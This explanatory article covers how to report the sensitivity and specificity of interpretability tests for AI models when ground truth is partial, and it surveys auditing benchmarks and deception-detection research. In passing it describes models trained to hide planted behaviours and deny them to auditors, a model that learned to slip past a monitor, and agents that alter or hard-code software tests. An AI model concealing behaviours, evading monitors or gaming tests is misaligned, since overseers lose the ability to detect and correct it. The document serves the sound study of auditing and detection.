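# How to report the detection power of an interpretability test when the ground truth is only partly known

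## What an interpretability test is and how a detection test is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which a training process sets automatically. The developers of a large language model (a network that produces text) design the training process, but they almost never know what mechanisms the finished network uses to produce its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

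An interpretability test is a procedure that examines a network's internals and reports whether a stated structure or behaviour is present. The target might be a concept the network represents, a group of connected parts that carries out a task, or a behaviour the developers would want to know about, such as deceiving users. Much interpretability research is exploratory, but an interpretability test, like a medical test, checks for one particular thing in one particular network. Asking a model questions and reading its replies is a different kind of test because it doesn't examine the internals.

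### What the tests examine and what they output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. Unlike the model's weights, activations depend on the text, and most interpretability tests work on activations. Below, h is the list of activations for one token at one layer.

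The simplest test is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts, labels each one for some concept (true or false, honest or deceptive), records the activations and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. With logistic regression, a common choice, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, built probes of this kind to detect AI agents that mislead users about what they have done. They ran records of the agents' work through an open model, scored every token the agent had written, and used the highest score for the whole record. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations carry information about the label. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, it does not show that the network uses this information, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection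 to the output.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

where training chooses the matrices W and the offsets b so that ĥ comes out close to h while z stays sparse. The design rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than h has entries, with only a few of them active at any moment. If so, each entry of z (a "feature") might line up with one concept. What comes out for a given token is a short list of active features and their strengths, without names. A person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess at a description. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in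 *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of the method and found that differences in design assumptions, evaluation objectives and experimental settings complicate any conclusion about how well it works.

A language model's last operation turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that operation to a middle layer, which produces a ranked list of tokens. If a model has learned to conceal the word "moon" and "moon" ranks near the top of the list, the investigator has a clue to what it is hiding. The method captures only an activation's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change from layer to layer. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tried both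 methods.

Activation steering changes h instead of decoding it. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model is writing and compares the text with what the model writes without the vector. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) obtained one such vector by subtracting the activations for dishonest responses from those for honest ones. Their tool returned the normal and steered replies side by side for the investigator to interpret.

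An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. They put placeholder tokens in the question and, at those positions, add the target model's recorded activations to the oracle's own, rescaled to match them in size. The oracle then answers in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the target model had learned to play the word game Taboo, hinting at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word ("tree") from the activations. A single demonstration doesn't show how often the oracle succeeds. On a set of twenty Taboo models, it was right 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

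Circuit discovery has the largest output of the six. The researcher picks a task and treats the network as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges are the connections between them. They then replace activations in one run with activations from another. For example, they might insert activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. They keep the parts whose replacement changes the answer and remove the rest. The remaining graph is the circuit, and researchers still have to work out what each part does.

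### From an output to a yes or a no

An interpretability test may output a score, a list of tokens, a paragraph of text or a graph, so it needs a hit rule to determine whether a given output counts as having found the structure. The rule is as much a part of the test as the probe or the oracle, because a different rule can give a different hit rate on the same outputs.

The hit rule for a probe is a threshold on its score. Zhang and colleagues tested one probe at three thresholds on the same 37 records, in each of which a language-model judge had found an agent making a false claim. The probe caught 19 percent of the records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns (steps in the agent's work with nothing to find). It caught 57 percent when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and all of them at 5 percent.

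Free text is harder to turn into a verdict. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a trial of oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One solution is to restrict the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment that asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. In one version, the researchers forced the next token to be one of those two words. They compared the oracle's scores for the two words and asked the question with the words in both orders, since the word that comes last may score higher because of its position.

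Sheshadri and colleagues scored whole investigations. An AI investigator with access to one of the tools questioned a model, then listed ten predictions about the model's hidden behaviour. A second language model judged whether any of the ten matched the true behaviour. Allowing ten guesses is more generous than allowing one. The judge also needs the right answer, which is available only because the researchers put the behaviour there.

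### Why the answers are missing

Medicine has established terms for evaluating tests. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), calls the test under evaluation the index test and the disease it should detect the target condition. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, such as a biopsy for prostate cancer.

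No definitive test exists for checking an explanation of how a neural network works. Sharkey and colleagues write that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation of a network's parts from a merely plausible one, and that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers usually address this by building test cases whose answers they know in advance. They can compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that they know the network's algorithm, or train a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a particular behaviour for testing. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

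Szablewski and colleagues describe model organisms, the constructed cases, as simplified proxies for undesired behaviours that emerge in ordinary training. Someone about to release a model to the public cares about those emergent behaviours, but there is no list of planted behaviours for that model to compare with the test's output. The evaluator therefore knows the truth about a few dozen networks built for the purpose and wants to draw conclusions about a network outside that set.

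### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a research team has an interpretability test for one kind of hidden behaviour, with a fixed rule for what counts as a hit. The team trains 20 models to have the behaviour and assembles 30 clean controls, which are models with no planted behaviour, though they may have behaviours nobody knows of. The team runs the test on all 50 models. The test flags 16 of the 20 trained models and 2 of the 30 controls.

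| | Behaviour planted | Clean control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) | 18 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 28 (true negatives) | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Two measures come from the columns. Write TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells.

Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 28/30 = 0.933

Sensitivity is the share of flagged cases among those with the structure, and specificity is the share of unflagged cases among those without it. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, here 0.067. Neither measure means much alone, since a test that flagged every model would have a sensitivity of 1. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give a real example close to this. At a low cut-off, a prostate cancer measure flagged 489 of the 499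 men who had significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98 percent, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men who did not, so its specificity was 16 percent.

The rows of the table are used to calculate the predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. A patient with a worrying result, or a company with a flagged model, wants to know the PPV rather than how often the test flags truly positive cases.

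PPV = TP / (TP + FP) = 16/18 = 0.889

NPV = TN / (TN + FN) = 28/32 = 0.875

For the prostate measure the PPV was 26 percent, in spite of the sensitivity of 98.

Predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of cases in the target population that have the structure. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for the base rate, the general formulas are

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

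NPV = Sp × (1 − π) / [(1 − Se) × π + Sp × (1 − π)]

*Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) shows how much the PPV can depend on the base rate. The example is a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93. A positive result has a PPV of about 98 percent for an 80-year-old man, with an assumed base rate of 80 percent, and below 5 percent for a 25-year-old, with an assumed base rate of 0.5 percent.

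In the invented example, the base rate is 20/50, or 0.40, because the team chose to build 20 models with the property and 30 without it. The PPV of 0.889 depends on that choice, so it would be a mistake to quote it for models in general use, where nobody has measured the base rate. Updating on a single result also takes more care than reading a row of the table.

Monaghan and colleagues treat a test's sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. Bossuyt and colleagues say they are not fixed properties, because error rates vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Habibzadeh cites a review covering 416 studies in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. The two positions are partly compatible. Both measures stay the same if only the proportions of sick and healthy people change, but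 they may change if the kind of sick or healthy person changes too. A sensitivity measured on planted behaviours therefore depends on both the test and the set of cases.

### Two meanings of "power"

Statisticians already use the word "power", and in a validation study it can refer to two different probabilities.

Detection power is the probability that the test, run as described, finds a structure of a stated kind and strength. Any statement of detection power has to include the kind and strength, because flattery that shows in many replies is a different target from a loyalty that appears only when the conversation turns to one country. The 0.80 in the example estimates the average detection power over the 20 models the team happened to build.

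Study power, in the ordinary statistical sense, is the probability that a validation study of a given size reveals a stated difference in the test's performance. *Surveillance Analysis and Sample Size Explorer (SASSE)*, a tool for planning disease surveillance in wildlife, defines power as the probability that a design correctly identifies an effect of a given size at a specified false positive rate. In diagnostic research, the effect can be the difference between the sensitivity that researchers believe a test has and a value they hope to rule out. *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets out the standard calculation in this form.

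Suppose the team wants to show that its test's sensitivity is above 0.60, with at most a 5 percent risk of concluding this when the sensitivity is only 0.60. If the 20 planted models are independent cases, the team needs at least 17 hits, one more than the 16 in the example. A test whose true sensitivity is 0.80 will get 17 or more hits in only about 41 percent of such studies. With 100 planted models, the chance of getting enough hits to show that sensitivity is above 0.60 rises above 99 percent. The larger study has greater study power, but the test's detection power is 0.80 in both.

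A test's detection power and a study's statistical power are easy to confuse, partly because both can be shown in the same kind of two-by-two table. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* uses such a table for study power, with a study's conclusions in place of a test's results, and labels the true-positive cell "power". High power in a paper may therefore mean that the test rarely misses, or only that the sample was large enough to detect the difference being tested for.

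Later sections return to the invented test and cover how far its two numbers, 0.80 and 0.933, can be trusted. Both numbers depend on the table's column headings, and therefore on how anyone knows which models have the behaviour.

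## Where the known answers come from and what they leave unknown

The invented table has one column for models with a planted behaviour and one for clean controls, so it is only as good as the reference standard, meaning the team's grounds for putting each model in its column. Interpretability researchers get a reference standard by writing the structure themselves, training a behaviour into a model, working out a mechanism by hand, labelling transcripts, or running an experiment whose outcome is the answer. Nearly all of these methods give decent evidence that a structure is present. Specificity depends on evidence that a structure is absent, which is much harder to get.

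### Structures that researchers write themselves

The most complete answer key involves no language model at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations on which to try sparse autoencoders. They begin with a list of 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every artificial activation, a random process picks which features are on and how strongly, and adds them up:

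a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is off) and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are on at once. Some tend to fire together, and others form hierarchies. For example, a feature for "golden retriever" might fire only when a feature for "dog" does.

Since the program records every cᵢ, a researcher can match an entry of the autoencoder to a feature and check it on every sample, whether the feature is on or off. This key can therefore supply both sensitivity and specificity. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report sensitivity as recall and PPV as precision.) The benchmark's main assumption is that real networks store concepts as sums of directions, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test. An autoencoder that fails when the assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, but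 passing is much weaker evidence that it will work on one.

Even with this key, somebody has to decide which features the recommended autoencoder ought to find, because it has only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that it learns roughly the first 4,096 on the list. To check the scoring itself, the same paper adds autoencoders whose quality is known in advance: two with randomised weights, one with a shuffled decoder, and a "perfect oracle" made from the true directions. A good score should separate the oracle from the random ones. Reconstruction quality may not separate them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used 3,200 listed directions, several autoencoders rebuilt the activations fairly well but recovered almost none of the directions.

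For circuits, the equivalent is a network that runs a program somebody wrote. Language models are transformers, which alternate between attention heads that move information between tokens and MLP blocks that compute on each token separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations. Operations on a single position become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information across positions become attention heads. One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks each x with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks, while the first and last of the four layers do nothing.

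A researcher knows what every part of a compiled network does, including which parts do nothing, so both sensitivity and specificity can again be measured. But compiled networks are unusual. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in these networks are zero and that their features don't share dimensions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to. A circuit discovery method tuned on compiled networks might therefore do badly on trained ones.

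Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more natural-looking networks to contain the same circuits. They assigned each part of the compiled program to a part of the new network. During training, they ran the network on one input, swapped in one part's activations from a second input, and made the matching swap in the program. They penalised any difference between the two outputs. An earlier version of this method used only that penalty, so the unassigned parts of the network could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output. The benchmark contains 86 networks, including one with a circuit that researchers first found in a real language model.

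That second penalty provides the evidence that the unassigned parts are not in the circuit, but only for inputs from the task. Gupta and colleagues state that these parts have no varying effect on those inputs but may have one on others.

Later work has mostly added cases. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the InterpBench training to 30 TracrBench cases and kept the 8 that passed their check. Their results also show why it helps to know which edges are outside the circuit. In the median test network, the true circuit contains only 5.7 percent of the edges. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.946, where AUROC is roughly the chance that a random edge inside the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. But when the method could keep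 at most as many edges as the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.534 and median recall was 0.462.

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. One difficulty is that researchers don't know which algorithm a network has learned if they train it in the ordinary way, but forcing a particular algorithm into it may make the network unusual.

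### Planted behaviours and clean controls

Model organisms are more realistic than networks with known mechanisms. Researchers know what behaviour they trained into the model and can usually prompt the model to show it, but they don't know how the network produces it. They can therefore check whether a test is right to report "this model has a secret loyalty", which lets them measure the test's sensitivity, but they can't check whether it has picked out the right attention heads.

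Specificity has to be estimated from the clean controls. Although one transcript can show that a behaviour is present, no number of transcripts can show that a control lacks it, because the behaviour might appear on a prompt that nobody tried.

When a test flags a supposedly clean control, the flag may be a false alarm or a correct detection. The same test output can therefore give different sensitivity and specificity, depending on which controls really have the behaviour. In the invented example, if further investigation shows that the 2 flagged controls have the behaviour, specificity becomes 28/28 and sensitivity becomes 18/22, or 0.82. If instead both flags were mistakes and 3 of the 28 unflagged controls have the behaviour, sensitivity falls to 16/23, or 0.70.

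How much this matters depends on the behaviour being tested for. The controls almost certainly don't conceal the word "moon", because it is hard to see how ordinary training would produce that. They may well flatter people, though, since ordinary chatbots do. Unfortunately, evaluators most want to detect the behaviours that could arise from ordinary training.

Comparing each model organism with its parent model helps somewhat. If the test flags the organism but not the parent, the extra training probably caused the flag. This result doesn't establish that the parent is clean.

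### Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers have studied a few circuits in real language models closely enough to use them as answer keys. The best known is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the key to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues identified this circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Roughly, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls this circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, but warns that heads may not divide so neatly into groups with distinct functions in other models and tasks.

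There is good evidence that the listed heads matter, because the researchers intervened on them and watched the output change. But they only assumed that the unlisted heads don't matter. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this assumption by restoring selected heads that the published circuit leaves out. The circuit then reproduced substantially more of the model's exact wrong answers and still got most of the right ones, so the hand-made list had left out heads that help produce the model's mistakes.

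Redundancy is one reason a list can be incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates sufficiency (the circuit alone gives the correct output) from completeness (the circuit has every part the model uses for the task). If two heads do the same job, a circuit with only one of them can be sufficient without being complete.

A circuit found by hand can therefore be used to measure a method's sensitivity, which is the share of the circuit's listed parts that the method recovers. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which treats the IOI circuit as ground truth, reports this percentage. The clean-control problem also arises within a single network, so the circuit can't be used to get a trustworthy specificity. If a method reports a head that isn't on the list, the method may be wrong or the list may be incomplete.

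There is a more basic objection to using one explanation as the key. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, work with simpler models, which make predictions from a table of inputs, and with explanations that give each input an importance. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different internal means. Suppose two models in the set are, apart from a constant,

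m = 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂

m′ = 0.5X₁ + 0.3X₂

Common metrics treat the coefficients as the ideal explanation but compare only signs and rank order. An explanation that makes both inputs positive and X₁ the larger gets full marks for either model, although the ratio of the weights is 7 to 3 in one and 5 to 3 in the other. The problem can be worse for image classifiers, where people mark the "correct" region of a picture and an explanation scores well for pointing there, regardless of which pixels the classifier used.

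Rawal and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how well the inputs it identifies as important predict the model's output, rather than by comparing it with an ideal explanation. They tested this measure on ten models built to mislead explanation methods about the models' reliance on a protected attribute such as race or gender. The correct explanation scored higher than the misleading ones every time.

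The linear example shows a problem with the scoring rule, since the two keys differ and a rule that compared sizes as well as ranks would distinguish them. The objection is stronger when people treat a published circuit as the only correct answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can replicate a model's behaviour, and that one circuit can have several interpretations. A discovery method that returned another working circuit would score lower only because its circuit differed from the published one. Scoring by prediction also has a weakness, because an input that the model ignores can still predict the output well if it is correlated with an input that the model uses.

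### Labels on transcripts: the case of deception

Another way to get known cases is to collect transcripts and have people label them, or have a language model label them by a rule that people wrote. The labels cover both classes, such as deceptive and honest, so in principle they can be used to estimate both sensitivity and specificity. For deception, though, the labeller has to go beyond what the model wrote and assume something about what it believed and was trying to do.

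Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. They describe three ways a label can go wrong.

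Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, unlike a poker player who bluffs. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. The transcript is consistent with both explanations, so an evaluator has to decide whether a correct detector should fire.

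A model whose reply is labelled dishonest may be playing a part. MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent at a secure facility and gives it a reason to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that everything was secure. MASK's rule labels this reply dishonest, but the reply also included stage directions about the character's posture and steady voice, which suggests that Gemini was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered an AI safety researcher.

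The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. An evaluator who knows that the model is Gemini would label this a lie. Telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always got it out of its MASK characters. This also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", but not when the prompt simply stated that the model was Qwen. The paper concludes that the plain statement had changed the model's belief, in which case its answer was honest.

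A labelling rule can also be too narrow. In another MASK case, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation and a visitor asks whether they do. The model admits that they know, then invents a pest control company and claims that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's knowledge, so it labels the reply honest. If a detector flagged the reply for its invented details, that would count as a false alarm.

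Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems and found each useful but insufficient.

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to produce, but the label still depends on belief. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase, it may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether fiction should count as false.
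- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** The authors thought this sound for the models of 2025, which wrote out any complicated plan. But every case labelled deceptive then contains an explicit statement of intent, and every case of silent deception gets the label "honest". Such data can't distinguish a deception detector from a detector of talk about deception.
- **Train model organisms.** Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, which may only add reflexes. Researchers can try to implant a false belief by training on documents that assert it, but this sometimes fails, especially for implausible beliefs. If they also train the model to hide the belief, it becomes harder to check that the belief is there.
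- **Study deception in the wild.** An agent that takes actions gives better evidence of its beliefs than a chatbot does. But natural cases have more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple cases generalise.** They might. Showing that they do would take the very examples that are missing.

### Measured counterfactual experiments

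Asking a question that an experiment can settle comes closest to avoiding these disputes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's CHIVE, which does this for behaviours that nobody planted. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator looks for something unexpected in the responses and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it. The investigator then edits the prompt in different ways and samples 30 new responses to each edited version, and a second model counts how often the behaviour occurs.

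In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min). The function returns values from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers balance the set between true and false claims so that it can be used to estimate both sensitivity and specificity. The false claims make good negatives because they involve edits that the investigator thought worth trying but that made little difference.

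The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces labeling errors due to chance. With 30 responses on each side, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 50 is very unlikely to be noise. The gap also excludes borderline edits, so the remaining items are probably easier to classify than a random sample of edits would be. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the pipeline with 10 responses per prompt, which raises the standard error to about 22 points and makes the labels noisier.

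CHIVE also produces a written explanation for each behaviour, such as "Gemma relied on the parameter names". Karvonen and colleagues do not treat these explanations as ground truth, because many are likely to be partly wrong or incomplete. They know only that a certain edit had a certain effect on a certain prompt, which is a fact about the network's behaviour, not its internals. A tool could describe an internal state correctly and receive no credit if knowing that state doesn't help to predict the edit's effect.

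They used the claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. An AI predictor read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools helped. On Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across different numbers of tool calls and token positions, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. The same kinds of tools had helped investigators with model organisms.

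The method only works for questions that an experiment can answer, and anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need the tool. The questions people most want interpretability to answer, such as whether a model silently suspected a test, have no clean experiment. In a companion post, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, like a coding mistake, and that the tools might work better on more sophisticated behaviours, but they still find the result discouraging.

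### Why researchers carry on with imperfect answers

An imperfect reference standard is often better for ruling a test out than for approving it. Both the lower-bound test for autoencoders and CHIVE are based on this reasoning. If a tool fails on questions of the right general kind when the answers can be checked, there is less reason to trust it when they can't. A pass justifies a smaller increase in trust, which depends on how closely the checkable questions resemble the uncheckable ones.

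Bad labels also matter less for some uses than for others. Smith and colleagues criticise MASK as a source of labels for individual transcripts, but they note that it was originally meant mainly to compare how honest different models are. If the labelling rule misses a similar share of lies in every model, the more dishonest model will still tend to look worse. Smith and colleagues call the existing benchmarks highly valuable, and they see practical reasons to build detectors for specific observable misconduct, such as an agent altering software tests so that its code passes. Such misconduct is different from strategic deception, but an evaluator can tell whether it happened.

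They also suggest a design that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more than half, the detector must be providing something useful, though it might not be detecting lies. In Werewolf, a party game in which the werewolves must conceal their role, a detector could succeed by recognising who is a werewolf, so the authors recommend checking it on related games. The change in win rate also doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

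## Sensitivity: how often the test finds what is there

In the invented study, the test flagged 16 of the 20 planted models, a sensitivity of 0.80. Suppose the test is an AI investigator with a tool for reading activations, and the team ran it five times on each model. The 16 could be the models it got right in all five runs, or in at least one. For a model that secretly favours one country, the team might have accepted "biased about politics" as a hit, or only the country's name. The investigator might have submitted one guess per run, or ten. An investigator without the tool might have found 15 of the same 16 models just by chatting with them.

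A hit rate means little unless the reader knows the unit counted, the hit rule, the number of guesses allowed and the rate without the tool. If each guess independently has a 3 percent chance of matching the planted behaviour by luck, a list of ten guesses will contain at least one match 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Some tests set no limit on guesses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that discovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many potentially concerning transcripts for a person to review. A hit there is less useful than a hit on a short list, because somebody still has to pick out the right transcripts.

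### Hit rates in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained two copies on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and two on 40,000 documents describing it. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one copy of each pair on replies rewritten to remove confessions of the behaviour. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train the other towards the rewritten replies and away from the original confessions.

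The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it wrote 25,000 tokens before choosing its ten predictions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had instructions to reject vague predictions, though such a judge also makes mistakes. Every overall rate is an average over 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models, but 16 runs on one model provide less information than one run on each of 16 models.

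With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. That is a share of runs, not the share of models that are detectable. The investigator found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the deference to users in only 17 of 64. Counting a model as found if any of its 16 runs succeeded would give a much higher rate. A behaviour with a 25 percent chance of being found in each run would have a 99 percent chance of being found at least once in 16 independent runs, but the investigator would have had up to 160 guesses across those runs.

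Black-box tools, which use only the model's text, raised the rate most. The best of them raised it to 58.0 percent by having a helper model write up to 100 varied openings at a time, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped less, and one of them, steering toward honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

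The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in hit rate with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points (40.2 to 46.9 percent) |
| Conversations | SFT | roughly none (about 34 percent) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

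So whether interpretability helps on AuditBench depends on which row best resembles the models people will have to audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows. Individual cases vary even more. On one copy trained on documents, chat alone uncovered the model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

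The tools also did better when judged on their own than when an investigator used them. To compare settings efficiently, the researchers had a judge read a tool's output alongside the true behaviour and decide whether the output would help an investigator who didn't know the answer. Part of the gap comes from this more lenient rule for counting a hit, since a clue is easier to recognise when you know what it points to. On a model that hard-codes answers to software tests, for example, the autoencoder turned up features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Part of the gap also arises because investigators didn't always use their tools. Those with the plain text-completion tool never used it in two thirds of their runs.

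A tool's stand-alone score measures whether its output contains useful information. The investigator's hit rate is closer to detection power because it measures whether this investigator can find and use that information. A more capable investigator might reduce the difference between the two.

Sheshadri and colleagues report investigations of only the 56 planted models, so nobody has measured the false-alarm rate of any AuditBench tool. The investigator is also told that a planted behaviour exists and encouraged to finish with close to the maximum number of candidates, so it would probably name something in a clean model too. Auditors can include clean models, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They report that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag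 two benign ones.

### The gain over black-box access

In AuditBench, the investigator has chat access whichever tool it is given, so a rate of 46.9 percent includes everything that chat alone would have found. The tool adds only the difference between that rate and the rate with chat alone. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues designed a benchmark around this difference.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and mileage. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation that cites irrelevant fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of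 at most one tool, and then predicted the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The unit is one prediction, which counts as a hit if it exactly matches the model's decision. The agent gets one guess, and the baseline is the same agent with the same ten examples and no tool.

| What the agent saw besides the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
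| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The numbers are percentages of correct predictions. The gradient method measures how strongly small changes in each field would affect the decision, and relevance patching is a related way to score the fields. These two tools added about 3 to 6 percentage points, while the others added almost nothing. If the model's explanations of its own decisions are truthful, asking for them works better than any of the tools.

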